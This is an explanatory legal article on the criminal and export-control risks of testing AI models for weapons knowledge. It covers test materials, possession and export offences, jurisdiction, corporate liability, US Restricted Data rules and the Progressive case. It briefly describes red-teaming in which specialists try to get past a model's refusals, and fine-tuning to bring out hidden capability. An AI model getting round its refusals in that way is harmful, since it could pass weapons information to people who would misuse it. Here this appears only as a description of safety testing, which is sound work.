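# Legal risks of testing AI models for weapons knowledge

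## What weapons-knowledge tests produce and why the law can reach it

A weapons-knowledge test measures whether an AI model knows, or can work out, information useful for making a weapon. AI developers run these tests, usually before releasing a model, as do government institutes and independent researchers. Most of the tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while others cover explosives or firearms. If a developer finds that its model could help someone make a weapon, it can add safeguards or hold the model back.

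In an ordinary test, a tester asks a model about a hard step in producing a chemical weapon, the model answers in detail, and the testing software saves the answer. The tester's computer now holds a file that may contain weapon instructions, even though the tester has built nothing and doesn't want anything built. Several countries have laws against possessing, making or passing on such a file. Legislators wrote most of those laws with spies, smugglers and terrorists in mind, but the wording often covers anyone who does these things. So a lawyer reviewing a test first lists which files it will create, who will hold them, and where they will go.

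### The tests and what they leave behind

The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists current test methods, including question-and-answer sets, task-based tests, adversarial testing and "human uplift studies", which compare people working with a model to people working without one. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes biological tests that use short-answer questions on weapons concepts, extended conversations about weapon design, and multi-step tasks in which the model drafts laboratory protocols. The table lists the five main kinds of test and the test materials (everything a test creates or uses) that each leaves behind.

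| Kind of test | How it works | Test materials |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice set | The model picks among fixed options and a program scores the picks | Questions, options, answer key, scores |
| Long written answers | The model explains or solves something in prose; an expert or a second model grades it | Prompts, full answers, marking guide, reference answers, graders' comments |
| Expert questioning, or red-teaming | A specialist talks with the model at length and tries to get past its refusals | Transcripts, the specialist's notes, a record of which approaches worked |
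| Human trial | One group attempts a task with the model, another without it | Both groups' written plans, chat logs, marking guide, whatever participants remember |
| Agent task | The model works through many steps using tools such as search and design software | Action logs, downloaded documents, code, design files |

The location of the dangerous material depends on the type of test. In a multiple-choice test, the model outputs only letters, which are useless on their own, and all the sensitive material is in the questions and answer key. When the model writes long answers, the answers themselves may be dangerous. Human trials increase the number of people who hold such material, including people in the control group, who may write weapon plans from textbooks and search results without any AI. An agent task can fill a folder with documents that no human has opened.

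Answer keys deserve more care than they usually get. A model's answer may be wrong, and often nobody knows until an expert checks it against the key. Someone with the right knowledge has confirmed each entry in the key, selected it because it matters, and paired it with the question it answers. The key would therefore be more useful to a thief than a thousand transcripts, and a prosecutor could more easily prove its usefulness. The same is true of marking guides that spell out what a complete answer contains, and of an expert's corrections to a flawed answer, which can turn a harmless failure into a working instruction.

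Two other materials, the specially prepared model and the final report, are easy to leave off the inventory. Under the EU code, testing teams should have access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety measures. The code also lists fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) among the ways to bring out a model's full ability. A tester may therefore hold a model that will produce weapons information on request, as well as the information it has already produced. In the final report, evaluators record what the model knows and how easily a user can circumvent its safeguards, as Bloomfield and colleagues note.

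What a model writes may be secret or controlled even if the model learned everything from public text. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model trained only on public data can still produce combinations and insights that go beyond any single source, and this ability is much of what the tests are meant to detect. A company's confidential test results are also not public, even if all the information that went into them was.

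### Five acts that laws penalise

Laws on weapons information attach to acts, and five of them matter here: possessing, making, receiving, communicating and exporting.

Of the acts the law may cover, possession is the clearest. It begins when the model's output is saved to a machine the tester controls and lasts until every copy, including backups, is gone. Whether the tester also made the record is less clear, because a model composed the text. But the tester wrote the prompt, ran the software and chose to keep a log, which may be enough to violate a law against making a record of certain information. Restricted Data, a US category of nuclear weapons information, can be secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it.

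The remaining three acts can occur when a tester shares the file. A tester who emails a transcript to an outside grader has communicated it, and the grader has received it. If the grader is abroad, the email may also be an export. Sharing the transcript with a foreign grader in the same building may be an export too. Under the US rule on "deemed exports", the regulator treats an American's sharing of controlled information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office as an export to Canada.

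One test can involve all five acts in an afternoon. The model answers, the software saves the answer, and the tester sends it for grading to a British citizen working in San Francisco. Deleting the file that evening ends the possession but does not undo the export to the grader.

### What the tester knew or intended

Most crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. Lawyers call this state of mind the fault element, and the prosecutor has to prove it. The usual grades are intent (the person aimed at a result), knowledge (the person was aware of the relevant facts) and recklessness (the person saw a risk and unreasonably took it). Some liability is strict, which means the act alone is enough.

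The grade matters to a tester because an honest purpose defeats some charges but not others. US nuclear law makes it a crime to acquire Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. A safety tester has no such intent, so that charge should fail. But a tester who has read the output and graded whether it is weapons information can hardly deny knowing what it is. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, a prosecutor can prove the offence of possessing information useful to a terrorist without proving any terrorist purpose, and the tester can then raise their good reasons as a defence.

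US export rules, for example, forbid Americans anywhere in the world to provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and two colleagues think that getting a model to describe steps toward such a weapon should not count as breaking this rule, because testing a model is a different activity from developing a weapon. That seems right given the rule's purpose. But when they wrote in December 2025, the Commerce Department bureau that administers the rule had issued no explicit guidance on the point, so their view is little reassurance to an employee who could face prison.

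Agent tasks raise the question of recklessness. A tester who lets a model download and write files unattended, knowing roughly what it will collect, cannot safely rely on the defence that they never opened the folder. Under strict liability, the tester's state of mind is irrelevant. The US export agencies can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving that anyone knew the rule or meant to break it, though a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

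### Exemptions, defences and licences

Testers sometimes say that they are "covered", and the word hides three different kinds of protection.

Conduct covered by an exemption does not breach the rule, but the exemption applies only to that rule. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), which is about computer security, gives the example of a US copyright regulation that exempts good-faith security research from the ban on breaking digital locks but expressly provides that the exemption is no defence under any other law. Similarly, New York's frontier-AI law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, but their professors are still subject to criminal law and export control.

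A defence applies later, when a person has done the prohibited act but can avoid conviction by pointing to something further, such as a reasonable excuse for holding a document. Laws differ on who must prove what. Under all of them, though, the police may search the office and take the computers before anyone considers the excuse, and a tester planning a study cannot know whether a court will accept it.

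A licence is permission that an authority gives beforehand to named people for stated acts, and it covers nothing outside its terms. It offers the most certainty but takes the most time. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a first US export authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their tests within weeks. The agencies can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to the same people, which suits a standing team much better than a one-off study.

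People also mistake some weaker assurances for these three. The US Justice Department's policy on computer crime directs prosecutors to decline cases about good-faith security research, but, as disclose.io notes, the policy expressly creates no right that a defendant could enforce. Under the EU code, companies promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who keep to certain conditions, but that promise does not bind prosecutors.

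### Why developers cannot simply stop testing

Models have become good at the subject, so running no weapons tests at all carries its own risk, though a cautious lawyer might advise it given all this. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each disclosed that their advanced models showed biological expertise, in many cases beyond that of human experts. Bloomfield and colleagues, who collected those disclosures, thought in December 2025 that models had probably not yet acquired the critical skills for turning a pathogen into a weapon, but might soon. That judgement is a year old and newer models have overtaken the ones it concerned, so it should not be treated as an upper limit on what models can do now.

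Leaving a model untested only delays the legal risk until release. If a public model gives controlled biological information to foreign users, the developer may be answerable for exports on a far larger scale than a test team could produce. Testing less is more tempting than not testing at all. A developer can reduce its legal risk by keeping foreign experts off the team or dropping the most sensitive questions, but it then learns less about what its model can do. In a submission to the White House in October 2025, OpenAI complained of "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation to test for CBRN risks without separate licences.

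For the largest developers there is a further reason: the law now requires them to assess these risks.

### The duties to assess weapons risk

The most direct duty to test comes from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, to evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duty by demanding documents, obtaining access to models and fining a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever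 is higher. The amendments described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) postponed a different set of duties, those for many "high-risk" AI systems, to December 2027 and later.

Unlike Article 55, the code of practice mentions weapons. Companies may choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the article, and those that don't must show adequate compliance in another way. Signatories must always assess CBRN risk. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a genuine search finds nobody suitable. Finally, they must work at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic wrongdoer would. This last requirement improves the science but adds legal risk, because a more thorough test is more likely to produce information that another law controls.

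California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", and must publish summaries of its assessments. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 prescribes no particular test, but a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation,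 so any test the company promises in its framework is compulsory in practice.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern in nearly the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it binds nobody as of 5 December 2026. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A comparable Illinois law takes effect on the same day, and Connecticut's has applied since 1 October 2026.

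Congress could override the state laws, and a Senate draft reported in September would do so (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

None of these laws excuses a breach of another. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are expressly cumulative with those under other law and "shall not be construed to relieve any party" of them. Article 55 contains no excuse either. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the outset that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance even with the AI Act. Where a law takes reasons into account, a legal duty to assess weapons risk may help a tester show a good reason for holding a file, but it is not permission to hold it. None of these duties falls on independent researchers, so they cannot cite one as a reason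 unless a developer has commissioned their work.

The two state laws define "catastrophic risk" to exclude any risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. This exclusion limits what the developer has to assess, but it does not make the information lawful to possess or send.

The duties can also require companies to hand over test materials. Under the EU code, a company's report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. For an American developer, sending weapons-related outputs to Brussels is a communication and possibly an export. The code allows redactions only where national security laws that bind the company require them. An export rule or a secrecy law on nuclear information probably qualifies,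 but it is much less clear whether an ordinary criminal law against passing on weapon instructions does. A company could therefore be required to send the regulator a document that another law forbids it to send.

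## Establishing which countries' laws apply to a test

A weapons-knowledge test can fall under the laws of several countries. Suppose a tester in London sends prompts to a model in Virginia, the logging service keeps its copy in Sydney, and a Canadian in Paris grades the answers. Five countries may each have a claim over part of the test. Their rules on when courts and regulators may act, called grounds of jurisdiction, depend on facts such as a person's location and nationality. The review therefore starts with a record of those facts, followed by the weapons laws.

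For each test material, the reviewer notes who makes it, reads it, sends it or could open it, where each person is at the time, and each person's nationalities, country of residence and employer. The reviewer also lists every server that holds a copy. Teams are most likely to miss backups, automatic logs and outside graders' own machines.

### Facts that bring in a country's law

People come under the law of the place where they act, but an act done over the internet can take place in more than one country. In *R v Sheppard and Whittle*, which SCL's *Internet Publication* (2010) reproduces in part, two men in Preston and Hull had put racially inflammatory material on a website hosted in California, where the material was lawful. They argued that publication had happened at the server. The Court of Appeal held that they could still be tried under the Public Order Act 1986, because "a substantial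 measure" of the activity took place in England, where they wrote, edited and uploaded the material. The server was merely a stage in transmission. A tester in London who writes the prompts and reads the answers should likewise expect English law to apply, wherever the model runs. It is much less certain whether English law would apply to a tester in California using a model on a London server.

Carrying a file across a border can also change which law applies. In the Court of Appeal case *R v AY* (2010), the defendant said he had downloaded explosives handbooks in Sweden, where possessing them was lawful. He still faced trial for possessing them in England, and the court did not rule on whether downloading them in Sweden could help excuse him. A tester who flies to London with transcripts on a laptop possesses them in England on arrival.

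The place of storage matters most where a statute ties possession to the storage device. Section 51F of New South Wales's Firearms Act makes it a crime to possess a digital blueprint for making a firearm on a 3D printer or electronic milling machine. The November 2015 text reproduced in *Possession of Digital Blueprints for Manufacture of Firearms* set a maximum penalty of 14 years, and the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Firearms and prohibited weapons offences* lists the section among the state's firearms offences. According to South Australia Police, New South Wales and Tasmania both define possessing a blueprint to include possessing a computer or storage device that holds it. A company with a server in Sydney could therefore possess the file there even if all its staff are elsewhere. South Australia had no such offence until 19 February 2026, according to South Australia Police's *New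 Legislation 3D Digital Blueprints for Firearms*, so the record should give the state as well as the country.

A country's laws can apply to its nationals and residents even when they are abroad. Under section 63A of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, UK nationals and residents who do something abroad are guilty of certain terrorism offences if the same act would have been an offence in the UK. One of these is the section 58 offence of possessing information useful to a terrorist. Section 58 therefore applies to the British grader in San Francisco from the earlier example, but not to an American colleague there unless that colleague is a UK resident. "UK national" also includes British Nationals (Overseas), a status many people from Hong Kong hold, so a reviewer should ask about every nationality a person has, not only the passport they travel on.

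Some laws apply because of where a technology comes from. The US Export Administration Regulations, which control goods and know-how with both civil and military uses, apply to US-origin items wherever they are. A German engineer who emails controlled American know-how from Munich to Seoul may need a US licence, even though no American takes part. It is unclear whether text that an American model writes for a user in Munich counts as US-origin, so the record should name the model's developer and the country where the model runs.

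A few offences apply to anyone, anywhere. Section 17 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Commission of offences abroad*, covers acts abroad that would be one of its listed offences if done in the UK. The list includes disseminating terrorist publications and training people for terrorism. In theory, a French tester who has never visited Britain could commit either offence in Paris. Both require a guilty state of mind, though. For dissemination, the tester must at least be reckless about encouraging or assisting terrorism, which a careful tester should not be.

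### When a tester possesses a digital file

Most of the useful authority on digital possession is English, and much of it concerns illegal images, so it applies to weapon instructions only by analogy. The usual starting point is a 1974 drugs case, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Brooks*, in which Lord Diplock said that people possess what they know is in their physical custody or control.

In *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied that idea to illegal videos that a man had received on his phone through WhatsApp. The prosecutor had to show that he knew he had a file or group of files and could access them, but not that he had opened them. Under the image offences, a defendant who did not know what a file contained can raise that as a defence. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act, however, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant was aware of the kind of information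 in the document, as the House of Lords held in *R v G; R v J* (2009), summarised by Mental Health Law Online. *R v AY* adds that the defendant need not know every detail.

Possession is easiest to establish when a transcript is on the tester's own laptop, because the tester can open it and knows what it is. The Australian Federal Police's *Man charged by NSW JCTT for possessing plans for firearms* (2021) reports a section 51F charge against a man who allegedly had a blueprint on his mobile phone. Deleting a file ends possession only if the person can no longer recover it. In *R v Porter* (2006), the court held that a man did not possess deleted images that he could have recovered only with specialist software he did not have. A company would struggle to use that argument if its IT staff could restore the file from a backup.

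It is harder to say whether a tester possesses a file in a cloud folder. *Okoro* suggests that a tester who knows about the file and can open it does, since the court equated control with being able to access a file, but the files in that case were on the defendant's own phone. If knowledge and access were enough, people would possess every web page they had heard of, so a court would probably also require something like the power to move or delete the file. A tester who set up the folder has that power, but it is unclear whether a grader with a read-only link would possess the file. Australian statutes are clearer. The New South Wales and Tasmanian definitions of possession include control of a blueprint on someone else's computer, inside or outside the state, and Sydney Criminal Lawyers describe the same rule for data in Australia's federal computer offences.

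Someone who reads text on a screen and keeps no copy possesses nothing afterwards, but often the software has saved a copy. In *Atkins*, a 2000 case discussed in *Okoro*, a man had viewed images without knowing that his computer saved them to a cache, and the court held that he could not be guilty of possessing copies he did not know existed. Few professional testers could claim not to know about saved copies, because most testing software is designed to keep logs. None of these cases decides whether a reader possesses the text while it is on the screen. Some laws, including a provision of UK terrorism law, penalise viewing in itself.

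Under *Okoro*, a tester possesses an automated log that nobody has read if the tester knows it exists and can open it. For section 58, the prosecutor must also prove that the tester knew what kind of information was in the log. The purpose of the test counts against the tester here, because someone who wrote 200 prompts to draw out bomb-making instructions can hardly claim to have expected something else. An engineer who maintains the server and knows only that logs exist could deny this knowledge much more credibly. These rules come from decided cases, but their application to AI logs is inference.

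### Whether model weights count

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A model may write weapon instructions on request even though no file on the disk contains them in readable form. No court appears to have decided whether possessing the weights counts as possessing the instructions.

The nearest English decision is a copyright case, in which Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. In the passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the High Court found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are the product of patterns learnt in training. If the weights do not store the photographs used to train the model, it is hard to see how they could store an instruction that the model has not yet written. This finding may not last, because Getty took the case to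 the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court in a copyright case also has to decide whether something is a copy, which is not quite the question a terrorism court would face.

The wording of other statutes supports the same conclusion. The law on extreme pornography expressly covers data "capable of conversion into an image". Section 58 covers electronic records but has no such words. Parliament has also created a separate offence for image generators. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it a crime to possess a "thing" (including a program, electronic information or a service) made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. This suggests Parliament doubted whether the existing offences covered the models themselves. Section 72 was not in force as of 5 December 2026, and it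 does not extend to weapons.

On the other side, the judges in *Sheppard and Whittle* agreed that electronically stored data was "written material", and the trial judge compared it to a closed book, which still contains writing. That comparison fits poorly with a model that composes a new answer each time, but much better with one trained on a weapons manual until it recites the text word for word. Ordinary weights are probably not a record of everything the model could produce, but a tester should handle a model trained on weapons documents as carefully as the documents themselves.

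The reviewer should also note whether the team downloads the weights or uses a model hosted elsewhere. In the Getty case, only the downloadable version of the model brought weights into the UK, because the web version ran on servers abroad (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

### Who answers for the act

Several people can be guilty of one act. The tester who saves the file is the obvious defendant, and under English law an employer's instruction is no defence. A contractor is in the same position and often at greater risk, working on a personal computer in another country without the company's lawyers nearby. The parties can agree in the contract who pays for a defence, but they cannot transfer guilt.

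A manager who never handles the file can still be liable for ordering the work. Under the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, a court in England and Wales can try a person who helps or encourages an offence as if they had committed it themselves, provided they knew the essential facts. A manager who approves the prompts and knows where the answers will go may meet that test. If the manager can also open the results folder, they may possess the files directly.

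The company's own liability in the UK widened on 29 June 2026, when section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force. If a senior manager commits any offence under UK law while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Section 250 replaces a rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 that covered only economic crimes. It applies to foreign companies as well as British ones.

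Job titles do not determine who is a senior manager, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), which suggests that heads of divisions and senior project managers could qualify. The head of a small testing firm almost certainly qualifies. Whether weapons testing is a "substantial part" of a large developer's business is debatable, and by July 2026 prosecutors had brought no case under the 2023 version of the law that might have clarified the phrase. Good compliance procedures are not a defence for a company, but prosecutors consider them when deciding whether to charge.

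Section 250 has an exception for conduct abroad that depends on the wording of the underlying offence. A company is not liable under the section if all the conduct took place outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. For example, a British senior manager of a Californian company who keeps a section 58 document in San Francisco can be guilty because section 63A covers UK nationals. The company should not be liable, because section 63A's definitions of nationals and residents include only individuals, so the company could not have committed that offence abroad. If the manager opens the file on a trip to London, part of the conduct has happened in the UK and the exception no longer applies. The exception also would not apply to an offence under section 17 of the 2006 Act, which covers any person's acts abroad, because a company is legally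 a person.

Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of an offence committed by any employee, not just a senior manager, if the employee acted within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This has been the rule since the Supreme Court's 1909 decision in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. An American developer therefore cannot protect itself by leaving the decisions to junior staff.

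### The blank record

The reviewer fills in one copy for each test material and adds a row to the second table for every person who handles or could open it.

| Test material | Entry |
|---|---|
| What it is, and which type of weapon it concerns | |
| How it comes into being (person, model or automatic log) | |
| Every storage place, including backups: provider, state and country | |
| Model used: developer, version, downloaded or hosted, country where it runs | |
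| Origin of any documents or know-how put into it | |
| Planned deletion date, and who could still recover it | |
| Reviewer and date checked | |

| Person and role | Employer, and its country | All nationalities; country of residence | Where they work, and any travel with the material | What they do with it | Can they open, copy or delete it? | Who ordered the work; is that person a senior manager? | Countries whose law may apply, and why |
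|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | | |

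## Checking for nuclear weapons information

US law treats nuclear weapons information more strictly than any other kind, because the information can be secret even if nobody in government has seen it. The secrecy rules come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and apply to private people as well as officials. If a model gives a detailed answer about weapon design, the tester has to ask whether the answer is secret under US law and who may see it. Canada and Australia go further in one respect, because people there may need a licence just to possess some nuclear information.

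### What counts as Restricted Data

The Act's secret category is called Restricted Data. The Energy Department's rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), follows the statutory definition. Restricted Data covers "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using that material to produce energy. The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. One such category, misleadingly named "Formerly Restricted Data", holds information on the military use of atomic weapons. This information is still classified, and the U.S. Code restricts sharing it with other countries.

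Read literally, the definition covers a school textbook's chapter on reactors, but the government has declassified a great deal of this information. The rule lists subjects that officials presume to be secret or open, and the table gives some of these subjects.

| Presumed to be Restricted Data | Presumed to be unclassified |
|---|---|
| Detailed designs and specifications of nuclear explosives, including retired ones | Basic physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering |
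| Weaknesses of US weapons to sabotage or unauthorised use | General effects of nuclear weapons |
| Details of the critical steps or components in producing nuclear material | General descriptions of how those production processes work |
| Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors do not need | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technology |

A reviewer can use these presumptions to sort draft questions before anyone runs them. The line often falls within a single subject, between a general description and the details, so a model can cross it by answering a harmless question too thoroughly. The presumptions are only a starting point for officials, who may decide differently about a particular piece of information.

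### Why information can be secret from creation

Most US government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data is different because its definition mentions neither an official's decision nor the person who produced the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". In March 1979, the media lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* that, under this theory, the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it, only that it met the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute required.

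The current rule complicates this theory. If a private party generates information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that it is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision, and the department must then publish a notice. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 10 August 2026.

The rule can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a model's answer is not Restricted Data until the Secretary signs a document classifying it, so a tester who has heard nothing from the government has none. On the second, the signature is needed only for information that is new to the government. The rule defines information as facts or knowledge, separate from the document that contains them, so a fact the department already classifies was secret before a model produced it. No court appears to have chosen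 between these readings. A tester should plan for the second, because a regulation cannot narrow a statute and an accurate answer about weapon design will usually match something the weapons laboratories already know.

Even information taken entirely from public sources can be classified. Under the rule, two unclassified facts can make a classified statement when combined in a particular way. A large collection of unclassified items can also become classified because of its selection, arrangement or completeness. This is a particular problem for answer keys, because an expert who picks 200 published facts because each one resolves a difficulty in weapon design has done the kind of selecting the rule describes. A leak does not automatically declassify information, although officials consider how widely known a fact is when they decide whether to classify it.

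Under the rule, anyone who generates a document that potentially contains Restricted Data must have the Energy Department review it before releasing it to the public. A research group that wants to publish transcripts from testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons may therefore have to get a review, even if it has never dealt with the department.

### The offences and their penalties

The criminal offences are in Title 42 of the US Code. The main one is section 2274, *Communication of Restricted Data*, and the same document also covers acquiring such data. The Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* covers tampering and disclosure by insiders. The table follows the text that the Government Publishing Office certified in September 2024.

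| Section | Who can commit it | Act | Fault element | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone | Communicating, transmitting or disclosing the data | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison; fine of $100,000 |
| 2274(b) | Anyone | The same | Reason to believe the data will be used to do either | 10 years; fine of $50,000 |
| 2275 | Anyone | Acquiring the data | The same intent as 2274(a) | Life in prison; fine of $100,000 |
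| 2276 | Anyone | Removing, altering or destroying certain documents used in nuclear work | The same intent as 2274(a) | Life in prison; fine of $20,000 |
| 2277 | Current and former government staff, contractors and licensees, and anyone who conspires to communicate or receive the data | Communicating the data to an unauthorised person | Knowing communication, with knowledge or reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | Fine of $12,500 |

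Sections 2274 and 2275 also cover attempts and conspiracies to communicate or acquire the data. A general offence in section 2273 of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* carries up to two years in prison for wilful violations of parts of the Act that have no penalty of their own, and of regulations made under certain listed powers. The classification rule cites the Act as a whole rather than those powers, so it is unclear whether publishing without the department's review could be a crime under section 2273.

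**Under these sections, a private person does not commit an offence merely by possessing Restricted Data.** Section 2274 punishes people "having possession of" the data, lawfully or not, only if they pass it on. Acquiring the data is a crime only with hostile intent, which a safety tester does not have. A tester who saves a model's answer and shows it to nobody should therefore be safe from prosecution under sections 2274 to 2277.

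A prosecutor who wanted to charge possession would have to use another law, most likely the Espionage Act. Section 793(e) of Title 18 covers people who have unauthorised possession of national defence documents and wilfully keep them instead of handing them to an official entitled to receive them. Congress wrote the section with leaked government documents in mind, and it is doubtful that it covers text written by a private company's model. Still, a tester who suspects that an answer is secret should restrict access to it and call a lawyer rather than file it with the other results.

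Sharing the data is the more serious problem. Section 2274(b) applies to someone who passes it on with "reason to believe such data will be utilized" to harm the United States or give an advantage to any foreign nation. The words "will be" help a tester who sends a transcript over a secure connection to one trusted grader, because the tester has little reason to think the grader will use it to harm anyone. But "any foreign nation" includes allies, so a tester who sends weapon design details to an allied government's institute is not protected by the alliance. Posting the transcript online is much riskier than either, because the tester has no control over who uses it.

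Former weapons scientists are attractive graders because they know the correct answers. Section 2277 makes them a special case, since they can commit the offence without any reason to expect harm. The department's rule also forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets in published literature. A private transcript is not quite published literature, but a physicist with a security clearance who marks a model's answer "correct" still gives the company confirmation it did not have.

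Only the Attorney General can bring a case, although since 1990 the U.S. Code has not required the Attorney General's express direction for charges under sections 2272 to 2276. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 to 2276. An article from CSIS, a Washington research institute, on six breaches of nuclear secrecy over three decades found disparities in how the government investigated and prosecuted people at different levels of the security hierarchy. It is hard to predict from that record how prosecutors would treat an AI company.

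### *United States v. Progressive*

The leading case on privately produced nuclear secrets, from 1979, concerns an article that freelance writer Howard Morland had written for *The Progressive*, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had no access to classified documents and worked from published material and interviews. He wanted to show that government secrecy about the bomb was futile and kept the public out of a debate about nuclear weapons.

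On 27 February the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They telephoned the editors on 1 March and met them the next day, warning that publication would break the law and help other countries develop thermonuclear weapons. They also offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

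The government relied on the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, which allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop a person who "is about to engage" in a violation of the Act. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Before granting the injunction, he proposed, without success, that five mediators try to settle the dispute. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until trial, so the government had to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning, along with irreparable harm.

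The magazine mainly argued that the information was already public. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that some of it was. But he found that the article contained vital concepts that no public source set out correctly, and that Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant information and put it together. He doubted that anyone could use the article as a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many scientists. However, he worried that a medium-sized country could use it to avoid dead ends and develop a weapon sooner.

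Warren also found that the defendants had "reason to believe" that publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, but he gave very little reasoning for this. He moved from the statute's test, whether the data "will be utilized" to cause injury, to whether publication "would injure" the country, which is easier to prove. He also did not separately address what the editors believed, though Erwin Knoll, the editor, had sworn that he was "totally convinced" the article would benefit the United States.

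In June 1979 the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. Two government reports containing the same concepts had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, after officials declassified them by mistake. Newspapers and magazines had also printed parts of the story since March. Warren rejected both arguments that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, holding that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain and that the press articles were too speculative and general to compare with Morland's.

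The case ended without resolving the legal question. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had researched the same subject. The Justice Department decided there was nothing left to protect and dropped the case. It said it might still bring criminal charges, but it never did. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October. Morland's article appeared that November.

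### How much the case decides

Warren's opinion is a precedent only in a weak sense, because a district court's decision binds no other court and the appeal produced no opinion. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, describes it as a continuing precedent for judges deciding classification disputes. Warren concluded only that publication would "likely" violate the Act, and he was deciding a civil application on written statements. In a criminal case, a prosecutor would have to prove the fault element to a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

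The facts also differ from those of an ordinary test. Senior officials had twice told the editors that the article was secret and that publishing it would do harm, so the editors could not easily deny having reason to believe it. A tester who has received no such warning is in a better position, but loses much of that advantage once the department gives one. The magazine also planned to publish the article publicly, while a tester may send one file to one grader.

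The case still matters to testers because it is the fullest discussion by a court of how the Act applies to people who assemble a secret from public material, which is close to what a language model does. An injunction may also be a more realistic threat than prison. The government obtained its first order against *The Progressive* one day after suing, before any court had made a final ruling on the law.

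### The First Amendment objection

The magazine also argued that the injunction violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. US courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order that stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

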